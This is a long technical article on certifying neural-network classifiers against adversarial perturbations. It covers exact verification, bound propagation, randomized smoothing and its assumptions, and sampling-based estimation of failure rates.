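# Probabilistic certification of neural networks under adversarial attack: the approaches and their assumptions

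## What a robustness certificate says and where chance enters it

A robustness certificate is a proof about how a neural network behaves when its input changes. In the simplest case, it proves that no change within stated limits, even one chosen by an attacker, alters the network's answer. Probabilistic certificates make a weaker claim, for instance that most such changes don't alter the answer, or that none do unless the random sample used in the check happened to be misleading. Researchers settle for the weaker claim mainly because the stronger one often takes too much computation to prove.

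Certification is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network misclassifies them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker can usually find such an alteration for a correctly classified image, and that most of the training methods meant to fix this weakness later failed against stronger attacks. A failed attack shows only that the defence withstood that attack, whereas a certificate covers every attack in a stated class, including those that nobody has invented yet.

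The threat model defines that class by listing what the attacker may change, know and do. Most of the literature limits the change by distance, letting the attacker replace the input x with any x′ in the norm ball B(x, r), the set of points no further than r from x. The two most common measures of distance are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image with 255 brightness steps, scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by all 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by 8 steps at once. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, such a change can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so radii in the two norms are not directly comparable. Neither ball covers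 every change a person would call small. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by a lot.

Classical certificates place no limit on the attacker's knowledge. For example, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) offers guarantees that hold even if the attacker knows the whole classifier.

### Exact verification and cheaper bounds

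Deterministic verification treats robustness as a search for a point in B(x, r) that the network classifies differently from x. A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always determines whether such a point exists. A sound but incomplete method sometimes gives no answer, even when the network is robust.

Most of this work concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, neurons that compute a weighted sum y and output max(0, y). Each ReLU is either on (y positive) or off. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function and linear programming answers the question quickly. The difficulty is that n neurons have 2ⁿ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their solver splits a neuron into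 its two cases only when necessary, and they proved it sound and complete.

*Reluplex* also proves that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check (here, by running the network on the proposed adversarial example), but nobody has found a fast general method for finding them, and such a method for any one of these problems would solve them all. The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", into a network. Each clause takes one ReLU. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for each term of the clause that is true and 0 for each that is false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum over n clauses is n exactly when all of them hold, so a fast way to decide whether the output can reach n would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Because inputs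 are real numbers, the construction also has to force each one to 0 or 1. The constraint printed in the *Reluplex* appendix also allows 0.5, but requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 for x between 0 and 1 allows only 0 and 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a bound on the size of the numbers involved, which is needed to prove that solutions are easy to check.

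NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, and it does not rule out faster methods that give up completeness. The most important of these is linear bound propagation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents a version known as CROWN. CROWN first finds an interval [l, u] that contains each neuron's weighted sum for every input in the ball, then bounds the neuron's output between two straight lines that are valid on that interval. Working backwards from the output, it replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until a single linear function of the input, a·x′ + b, lies below the quantity of interest. The minimum of that function over the ball is a·x + b − r‖a‖, where the norm of a is the dual of the one that defines the ball (ℓ1 for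 an ℓ∞ ball, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 ball). If the quantity of interest is the score of the right class minus the score of a rival, and the minimum is positive for every rival, the certificate holds.

A toy network shows how the choice of bounding line can loosen the bound. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) always equals x, so its true minimum over [−1, 1] is −1. The upper line for the second neuron is (1 − x)/2. For the first neuron, any line sx with slope s between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the resulting lower bound on the output is −1 − s. This bound is exact with s = 0, but it is −1.5 with s = ½, the slope that an earlier method called Fast-Lin would choose. If safety required the output to stay above −1.2, Fast-Lin's choice would fail to certify a safe network. CROWN can pick slopes neuron by neuron, which improved on Fast-Lin's certified radii by up to 26%, and it handled networks of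 over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Current verifiers combine the two ideas by computing linear bounds and, where the bounds are too loose, splitting neurons or input regions and bounding each piece again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties, while a deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without splitting proved 544, though the simple entry's results cover 17 benchmarks and the winner's cover 24.

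These results are strong, but the methods still leave many images uncertified and can run for a long time without an answer. For a CIFAR-10 network trained to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, while the network's ordinary accuracy was 83.54%. At 8/255, another such network reached 35.49% certified and 57.19% ordinary accuracy. For a wider network at 2/255, one image in seven was still undecided after 1,000 seconds. Software that implements a sound algorithm can also have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which every problem has a hidden counterexample, so any "proof" of robustness probably exposes a bug.

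### Five places where chance can enter

In the table, h is a classifier, c is a class, and Pr is the probability over whatever is listed in the first column. The margin m(x′) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so a positive margin means the classification is correct.

| What is random | Certified statement | Who sets the distribution | What undoes it |
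|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | for all x′ in B(x, r): h(x′) = h(x) | nobody | a bug in the verifier |
| Noise η that the defender adds | for all x′ in B(x, r): g(x′) = g(x), where g(x) is the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + η) = c] | the defender | the noise in use differs from the noise in the proof |
| The perturbation u | Pr[h(x + u) = h(x)] ≥ 1 − ε | the assessor | real perturbations follow another law, or an attacker picks them |
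| The future input X | Pr[for all x′ in B(X, r): h(x′) = h(X)] ≥ 1 − ε | the source of the data | later inputs differ from earlier ones |
| The network's weights w | Pr[for all x′ in B(x, r): h_w(x′) = c] ≥ 1 − ε | the designer or the training process | the deployed weights come from elsewhere |
| The sample S behind an estimate m̂ of the worst margin | Pr[m̂(S) ≤ m(x′) for all x′ in B(x, r)] ≥ 1 − δ | the assessor | the sample's extremes are a poor guide to the true extreme |

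The meaning of a certificate depends more on where "for all" appears than on whether "Pr" appears. The guarantee in the second row still covers all perturbations the attacker is allowed. Its probability is part of the definition of g, the smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier f most often gives under noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's prediction stays the same within a radius that grows with how consistently f gives that class. Because the probability enters through the definition of g, Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes randomized smoothing from probabilistic robustness, although both involve random perturbations.

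The third row is probabilistic robustness proper, where "for most" replaces "for all". *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that worst-case robustness, averaged over inputs, never exceeds probabilistic robustness. It also proves that the two are equal under the least favourable perturbation distribution, if distributions that put all their weight on one point are allowed. An attacker who can find the worst point in effect chooses such a distribution. Probabilistic robustness therefore depends on the distribution the assessor assumes. Wang and colleagues observe that this distribution is rarely known in practice, and the Gaussian and uniform distributions in the literature are illustrations.

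When the inputs are random, "for all" moves inside the probability, so a share 1 − ε of future inputs withstands every permitted attack. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future inputs and does not establish whether a given input is among those that withstand attack. The earlier rows give pointwise guarantees, which are about one particular x. Marginal results usually assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The rows can also be combined, as in Zhao's total statistical robustness, which averages over both random perturbations and random inputs.

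A certificate over random weights is of little use unless it specifies whether the attacker chooses a perturbation before or after the weights are drawn. Suppose training yields one of a hundred equally likely networks, each with a single weak spot in the ball that no other network shares. An attacker who must choose before the draw succeeds 1% of the time, while one who sees the finished network always succeeds. So "for all x′, Pr[h_w(x′) = c] ≥ 0.99" is true, but the statement in the table fails for every ε below 1.

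The last row differs from the others because the property involves no chance. The worst margin in the ball is a fixed number, and only the evidence about it is random. Without further assumptions, no finite sample can prove that it is positive, because the margin may fall below zero at a point that was not sampled. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to CLEVER, a score that estimates the safe radius from sampled gradients with extreme value theory. They grant that it reflects robustness but say it is not a certified lower bound. SobolBox, a sampling-based entrant in the 2026 competition, declared 204 properties proved, though its author calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers logged only two incorrect results against it, which is a respectable record for a search tool but does not make its answers proofs.

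### Failure rate, confidence and the number of trials

The table contains two small numbers, ε and δ, which are easy to confuse. The failure rate ε is the largest share of perturbations (or inputs, or weight draws) that may change the network's answer under the certificate. The confidence is 1 − δ, where δ bounds the probability that the sample drawn in the experiment was unrepresentative enough to support a false certificate. More trials reduce δ but cannot push ε below the true failure rate.

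A certificate can have a chance of being wrong without allowing a failure rate within its radius. Cohen and colleagues ran their smoothing procedure with δ = 0.001 (they write α), which allows a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius within which g is not robust. A correct certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. The 0.1% applies to each image separately, so the expected number of false certificates across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could be as high as ten.

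Two inequalities turn a count of failures into a bound on the true rate p. Suppose n independent trials produce k failures. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed average can stray from the true one, and it gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Hoeffding's bound is simple and holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, but it does not get tighter when failures are rare. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial probabilities instead. It is the largest failure probability p at which k or fewer failures in n trials would have probability at least δ.

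For k = 0 the Clopper–Pearson calculation fits on one line. If the true failure rate is p, then n clean trials in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the bound p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n), the same expression that Cohen and colleagues use when every noisy copy of an image gets the same class. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most e^(−εn), it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For ε = δ = 0.001, this comes to 6,908 trials, or 6,905 without the approximation. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 3.45 million trials without a failure for the same claim. One failure among the 6,908 would raise the Clopper–Pearson bound from 0.001 to about 0.0013.

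The number of trials the rule requires does not depend on the number of pixels or neurons, which explains much of the appeal of sampling for networks that exact verification cannot handle. Raising the confidence by cutting δ to one in a million only doubles the count, to 13,816, but certifying a failure rate of ε = 0.000001 at the original confidence takes 6.9 million clean trials. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the stated distribution, and that the assessor fixed n beforehand. An assessor who restarts after every failure until a run of 6,908 trials is clean can no longer claim 99.9% confidence.

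## Certifying against any attack by adding random noise to the input

Exact verifiers and bound propagation analyse a network's internal computations, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by certifying a smoothed classifier g, which returns the base classifier f's most frequent answer when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate is added to the input. In practice, the defender approximates g by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The theorem that gives the certified ℓ2 radius holds for any f.

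Advocates of smoothing stress that all the randomness comes from the defender, who chooses the noise distribution and draws the noise, and that the attacker may search the whole ball knowing f, σ and the voting procedure. *RRISE* (2026) describes the guarantee as covering any perturbation within the radius, "no matter its source".

Smoothing also has practical advantages. *Position* (2025) notes that exact methods require large changes to training and limit the choice of architecture, while smoothing changes only what happens before the first layer and after the last. Cohen and colleagues add that a defender who wants a robust smoothed classifier g only needs a base classifier f that classifies noisy images well. The defender can therefore use ordinary supervised learning, which the field is good at, instead of having to solve an open problem.

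The guarantee depends on how far an attack shifts the noisy copies relative to σ, the standard deviation of the noise along any single direction, including the attacker's. With σ = 0.25, an attack of ℓ2 size 0.5 shifts them by two standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues also suggest an intuition, that large random changes "drown out" small adversarial ones. The same noise moves a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels by an ℓ2 distance of about 97, nearly 200 times the length of the attack, but this comparison makes the method look stronger than it is. The distance is so large only because the noise is added to 150,528 coordinates.

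### From differential privacy to a tight bound

The first proof came from the theory of privacy. Differential privacy limits how much the output distribution of a randomized computation can change when one record in a database changes. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their defence, PixelDP, adds enough noise that a randomized scoring function A satisfies

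Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^β · Pr[A(x′) ∈ S] + γ

for every set of outputs S and all x and x′ within a chosen distance L of each other. (The privacy literature writes ε and δ for β and γ.) If every score lies between 0 and 1, the average scores obey the same inequality. Let s₁ be the average score of the top class at x and s₂ that of its closest rival. At x′ the top class still scores at least (s₁ − γ)/e^β, and no rival scores more than e^β·s₂ + γ. The prediction therefore survives if

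s₁ > e^(2β)·s₂ + (1 + e^β)·γ.

The condition already accounts for γ, so γ is not a chance that the certificate fails. Since no score exceeds 1, rare breaches of privacy can change an average score by at most γ.

Any computation on the output of a differentially private step is also private, so a designer can add the noise at any layer, provided they can bound how much the earlier layers magnify a change in the input. To avoid retraining a large network, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise to a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of Google's pretrained Inception-v3 classifier. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and they certified 59% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks smaller than 0.09. As far as they knew, nobody had certified a network on a dataset of that size before.

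However, the bound was loose. With the paper's settings of β = 1 and γ = 0.05, the Gaussian noise added to the image must have σ ≈ 2.54L. With two classes, the condition holds once the top score exceeds 0.903, and the certified radius is then L, or 0.39σ. If the scores are vote shares, the tight theorem derived below gives a radius of 1.30σ for a top share of 0.903.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) improved on this by replacing the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, indexed by an order a. Moving a Gaussian by a distance r creates a divergence of a·r²/(2σ²), and running f on the noisy copies cannot increase it. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence that could change the winner of the vote, so any shift that produces less divergence cannot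 change the winner. They also showed that Laplace noise gives certificates in the ℓ1 norm, where the size of an attack is the sum of the absolute changes. If the top class has a share p_A of the vote, its closest rival has p_B, and the noise has scale λ, the ℓ1 radius is −λ·ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

Cohen and colleagues then found the largest ℓ2 radius that can be certified from the vote shares under Gaussian noise. For σ = 1 and vote shares p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the PixelDP argument certifies a radius of 0.55, the Rényi argument 1.91, and their theorem 2.33.

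### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f returns A on a share p_A > ½ of the noisy copies of x. The attacker replaces x with x′, at distance r. The defender adds the same kind of noise, so the noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred at x′. The smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A on more than half of them.

The proof assumes nothing about f except its vote share p_A, so it must hold for the worst f with that vote share. Let D be the region of input space where f returns A, which has probability p_A under the Gaussian centered at x. The worst f is the one whose D has the smallest probability under the Gaussian centered at x′.

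For each point z, let t be its position along the line from x towards x′, with t = 0 at x and t = r at x′. The ratio of the two densities at z is

(density around x′) / (density around x) = exp((2rt − r²) / 2σ²).

All the other coordinates cancel, so the ratio depends only on t and rises with it. Points with low t, on the side of x facing away from x′, lose the largest share of their probability when the Gaussian moves from x to x′. The worst f therefore returns A exactly on the half-space H of points with t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Here Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so H has probability p_A when the Gaussian is centred at x.

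A swapping argument shows that no region with probability p_A at x has lower probability than H at x′. Let D be any such region, and let k be the density ratio on the boundary of H. Since D and H are equally probable at x, so are the part of D outside H and the part of H outside D. When the Gaussian moves to x′, the probability of the part of D outside H is multiplied by at least k, because every point there lies beyond the boundary, while the probability of the part of H outside D is multiplied by at most k. D therefore has at least as much probability as H at x′.

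This is the argument of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result showing that the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample compares the ratio of their densities with a threshold. Here the two distributions are the original input plus noise and the attacked input plus noise, and the worst base classifier is the best test for telling them apart.

Under the Gaussian at x′, t has mean r and standard deviation σ, so H has probability

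Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

This exceeds ½ exactly when the expression inside the brackets is positive, which gives the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64. An attack of size 0.3 could cut A's share of the vote to 0.75 at worst. With the same σ, a share of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, and 0.999 gives 1.55.

### More classes, and the meaning of "tight"

When there are more than two classes, A can win without a majority. Let p_A now be a lower bound on A's share at x, and p_B an upper bound on the share of every other class. The same argument in reverse shows which region gains the most from the attacker's move. It is a half-space on the side of x′, and it limits any rival's share at x′ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A stays ahead until this equals the lower limit on its own share, which happens at

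R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the two-class formula again. The general form can certify a radius even when no class has a majority. If A gets 45% of the vote and no other class gets more than 20%, the radius is 0.36σ, whereas the two-class formula certifies nothing.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) explains that certifying the extra radius requires bounds on the shares of all the classes that hold simultaneously. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error δ by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet, and this loosens each bound. Some earlier work split δ less strictly, and the paper gives a counterexample showing that dividing it by two is not enough. Its own method merges unlikely classes into groups, so that δ is divided among fewer bounds.

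Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the same information, provided p_A + p_B ≤ 1. For any x′ farther than R from x, they construct a base classifier that has exactly these vote shares at x but whose smoothed version changes its answer at x′. This base classifier returns A on one of the two half-spaces, B on the other and some other class in between. Hong, Wang and Hong (2022), in *UniCR*, checked the published bounds numerically. Their computed radii closely matched the formula of Cohen and colleagues, while the PixelDP bound was far smaller than the computed radii.

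The certificate is tight only in a narrow sense, because a particular g may be much more robust than its certificate. In one dimension, let f return B on a short interval centred at x and A everywhere else. If 40% of the noisy inputs land in the interval, then p_A = 0.6 and R = 0.25σ. Moving the input away from x in either direction lowers that percentage, so g returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. For a linear two-class f, by contrast, R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The tightness result is also specific to Gaussian noise, and Hong and colleagues found other noise distributions that certify larger ℓ2 radii.

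### Estimating the vote

The theorem uses exact vote shares, which nobody can compute for a real network. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate them by sampling, with one procedure for making predictions and another, which requires more computation, for certifying those predictions.

The prediction procedure PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It returns the leader if a binomial test rejects, at level δ, the hypothesis that the two classes are equally likely, and abstains otherwise. With 100 copies, δ = 0.001 and all the votes going to two classes, it needs at least a 67–33 split to return an answer. The probability of returning a class other than g(x) is at most δ.

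On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% when it used 1,000 and 1% when it used 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that g would have misclassified, so using 100 copies instead of 10,000 reduced accuracy only from 69% to 65%.

The certification procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as a guess at A.
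2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns A.
3. Use the Clopper–Pearson method to turn the count into a lower bound p_A that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. If p_A is ½ or less, abstain. Otherwise return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the class chosen in step 1 may have led the small sample by chance, and reusing the same votes would count that chance lead as evidence. A wrong guess in step 1 does not make the procedure unsound. A class that is not the true winner has at most half of the vote, so step 3 will almost always produce a bound below ½ and CERTIFY will abstain.

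If f returns A on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound on A's share is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of 1.145, compared with 1.163 if A's share were known to be exactly 0.99, so estimating the share by sampling reduces the radius only slightly here. The defender can also stop sampling early when the result is already clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) does this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid however often the defender checks them during sampling.

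No attack within R changes g's answer, but an attack of size close to R can bring the vote near a tie, and PREDICT will then abstain most of the time. Cohen and colleagues point this out and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A leads by a margin, which can be calculated with the half-space formula. With two classes, p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, A is guaranteed a majority out to a radius of 1.16, but three quarters of the vote only out to 0.83. When A's expected share is three quarters, a vote of 100 copies abstains about 3% of the time.

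### The 3.8σ ceiling

The number of samples limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. Suppose f returns A on every point of the input space, so that the true radius is infinite. After 100,000 votes for A out of 100,000, the lower bound at δ = 0.001 is

p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. CERTIFY therefore cannot return a radius above 3.81σ with this many samples. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Dividing δ among 1,000 classes, to use the multi-class formula, lowers the ceiling at 100,000 samples to about 3.6σ.

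In practice, a defender who wants larger radii has to raise σ, which makes the images harder for f to classify. Cohen and colleagues showed this trade-off on ImageNet in 2019 by running CERTIFY on 500 test images with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which CERTIFY returned the correct class and a radius of at least the stated size.

| Noise level | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 |
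|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the ceiling, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.50. (A summary table in the paper credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, but the ceiling rules that out and the detailed results give σ = 1.00.)

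The headline certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5. Because it was measured on only 500 images, its margin of error is about four percentage points either way. The 0.1% chance that each certificate is false has a smaller effect. Cohen and colleagues correct for it and get a lower bound of 48%, at 99.9% confidence, on the true figure for those images.

At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues also compared it on CIFAR-10 with a scaled-up version of the convex-polytope method, using the same small network architecture for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. The comparison is slightly uneven because the polytope certificates are deterministic, while each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false.

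All of these results depend on training f with noise. The theorem doesn't require it, but a network trained only on clean images often misclassifies the noisy copies because they are so unlike its training data. Lecuyer and colleagues got almost no certified accuracy when they left the noise out of training. Cohen and colleagues got their best results when they trained and certified with the same σ, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists the dependence on noise-augmented training among the main limitations of randomized smoothing.

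### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem and the two procedures rest on the following conditions:

- The attacker's change has an ℓ2 length below R.
- The noise is truly Gaussian, independent across coordinates, and has the same σ at x, at x′ and in the deployed system. Computers only approximate such noise.
- The defender draws fresh noise for each query, and the attacker does not know the draws when choosing x′.
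- The defender applies the same f to every noisy copy, whether the input is x or x′. Beyond that f can be anything, including a function that is itself random, and the attacker may know its weights.

The noise draws need to be secret because a deployed system only estimates g. An attacker who knows everything about g, which is a fixed function of the input, still cannot change its answer within R. But if the system reuses the same 100 noise vectors for every query, the vote becomes an ordinary deterministic classifier, and an attacker who knows the vectors can search for an x′ that fools those particular copies. With fresh draws, the attacker has to choose x′ before the noise is drawn, and the chance of a wrong answer is at most δ per query.

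That chance grows with repeated queries. An attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times at δ = 0.001 has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, an attacker can improve the odds of getting a false robustness result from a PixelDP network in only two ways, by resubmitting the input or by taking control of the network's source of randomness.

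The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f. A single point has zero probability under a Gaussian, so f can misclassify x even when g classifies it correctly with a large certified radius. There may also be adversarial examples for f arbitrarily close to x. A company that certifies g but deploys f alone to avoid the extra computation of the vote therefore has no guarantee. The certificate shows that g's prediction at x is stable, but not that it is correct, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct predictions.

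Changes to the voting procedure can break the guarantee less visibly. A fixed processing step after the noise preserves the guarantee, because the step becomes part of f. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a popular design of this kind, in which an off-the-shelf diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labels it. Discarding some of the noisy copies before the vote can break the guarantee. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a system that discards nine copies in ten, for instance because f was not confident about them. If A wins 90% of the remaining votes, putting p_A = 0.9 into the formula would be wrong, because the Neyman–Pearson argument applies to the event that a copy survives and gets the label A, which has a probability of only 0.09.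 A's share among the survivors can change much faster as the input moves, because the survival rate changes too.

They give a one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which f labels 0, and copies above 1, which f labels 1. For an input at −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the ordinary formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but the decision boundary is at 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues found the same failure in a released confidence filter, verifying label changes inside radii computed from the remaining votes.

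The repair is to keep the discarded copies in the total when computing p_A and p_B, and to use the multi-class formula. It leaves the classifier unchanged and needs no extra runs of the network. In the counterexample, p_A and p_B become 0.184 and 0.136, and the certified radius is exactly 0.1.

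## Estimating failure rates under random perturbations by sampling

Randomized smoothing counts how often noise changes the base classifier's answer and uses that count to derive a worst-case guarantee for a different classifier, g. The count can also directly certify probabilistic robustness, which means that at most a fraction ε of random perturbations changes the network's answer. This certificate applies to the original network, so users can run it without a vote.

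Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue for this weaker property with the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a driverless car. A useful network for this task is unlikely to be robust to every small perturbation, and one that was would probably be too large to verify exactly. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. A yes-or-no verdict is of little help, because it would be "not robust" both for a network that fails on one perturbation in ten and for one that fails on one in a trillion. Some risk is acceptable in most applications, so it is enough to show that the failure rate is below the acceptable level.

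Zhao connects this argument to safety engineering. Standards such as IEC 61508 set numerical limits on risk, for example on the probability that a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown fails when needed. A network's failure rate can be used in calculating a system's risk, although Zhao notes that engineers still lack a rigorous method for deriving the whole system's failure rate from the network's. Both papers limit the argument to perturbations that arise by chance. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more against a capable adversary.

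### The definition and its hidden input

Let D(· | x) be the distribution of perturbed versions of an input x. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier h at x is

PR(x; D) = Pr[h(X′) = h(x)], with X′ drawn from D(· | x),

and the failure rate is p = 1 − PR(x; D). A certificate states that p ≤ ε.

The result depends on D as much as on the network. Even the uniform distribution over an ℓ2 ball, which sounds like the most neutral choice, puts nearly all its samples close to the full radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, fewer than one sample in twenty trillion falls more than 1% short of that radius, so the certificate in effect covers perturbations of only one size.

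An assessor can estimate p, the probability that a random perturbation makes the network fail, by drawing perturbations and counting failures. This works well when failures are common, but if p is 10⁻⁸, estimating it to within about 10% takes roughly ten billion draws. The alternative is to calculate a bound on p from the network's weights, as *PROVEN* (2018) does.

### Reaching rare failures level by level

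Webb and colleagues get around this cost with adaptive multi-level splitting, a technique with roots in 1951 work on how particles pass through matter. They give each perturbed input a score s(x′), the highest score of any rival class minus the score of the original class. This is the margin with its sign reversed, so a failure is an input with s ≥ 0. Instead of waiting for a failure, the method climbs towards it through a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0, using the identity

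p = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}].

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw N perturbed inputs from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that a share ρ of the samples reach, or at 0 if that score is already positive. Record the share of samples at or above the level.
3. Discard the samples below the level and replace them with random copies of the survivors.
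4. Move every sample M times with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which proposes a small random step and accepts or rejects it so that the samples come to follow D restricted to the region above the level. If D is uniform, the rule accepts any step that stays in the ball and above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares to get the estimate of p.
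6. If the running product falls below a threshold P_min, stop and return zero.

Webb and colleagues added the last step. Without it, the algorithm would never finish on a network with no failures, because the levels would keep rising without reaching 0.

With ρ = 0.1, each level divides the probability by ten, so eight levels reach a rate of 10⁻⁸. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the eight levels take about 80 million runs of the network. Under ideal conditions the error is again around 10%, with less than a hundredth of the runs that plain sampling needs.

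Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a network small enough to verify exactly, which takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties that come with the network, 172 can fail. Splitting correctly identified whether each of the 500 can fail, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per property and found no failure for 8 of the 172.

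On larger networks, splitting was checked only against plain sampling, and the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them. For a network with about two million parameters, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour. Splitting needed more moves per level for inputs with more dimensions. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy, while CIFAR-10 needed more.

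Failure rates can also add information to a yes-or-no answer. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier with the convex-polytope method to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, and measured its failure rates during training. The training also made the network more robust at 0.2, but robustness at 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. The polytope certificates could not have revealed this, because computing them at 0.2 or 0.3 exhausted the graphics card's memory.

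### Why the estimate is not a certificate

The estimate from splitting is correct on average if the scores have a continuous distribution and each level starts from perfect samples of the region above it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the samples in real runs are imperfect, because they make only finitely many moves and many of them descend from the same survivor. Their paper has no theorem that bounds how far the estimate from a run with given N and M may be from p, so the estimate has no guaranteed confidence 1 − δ.

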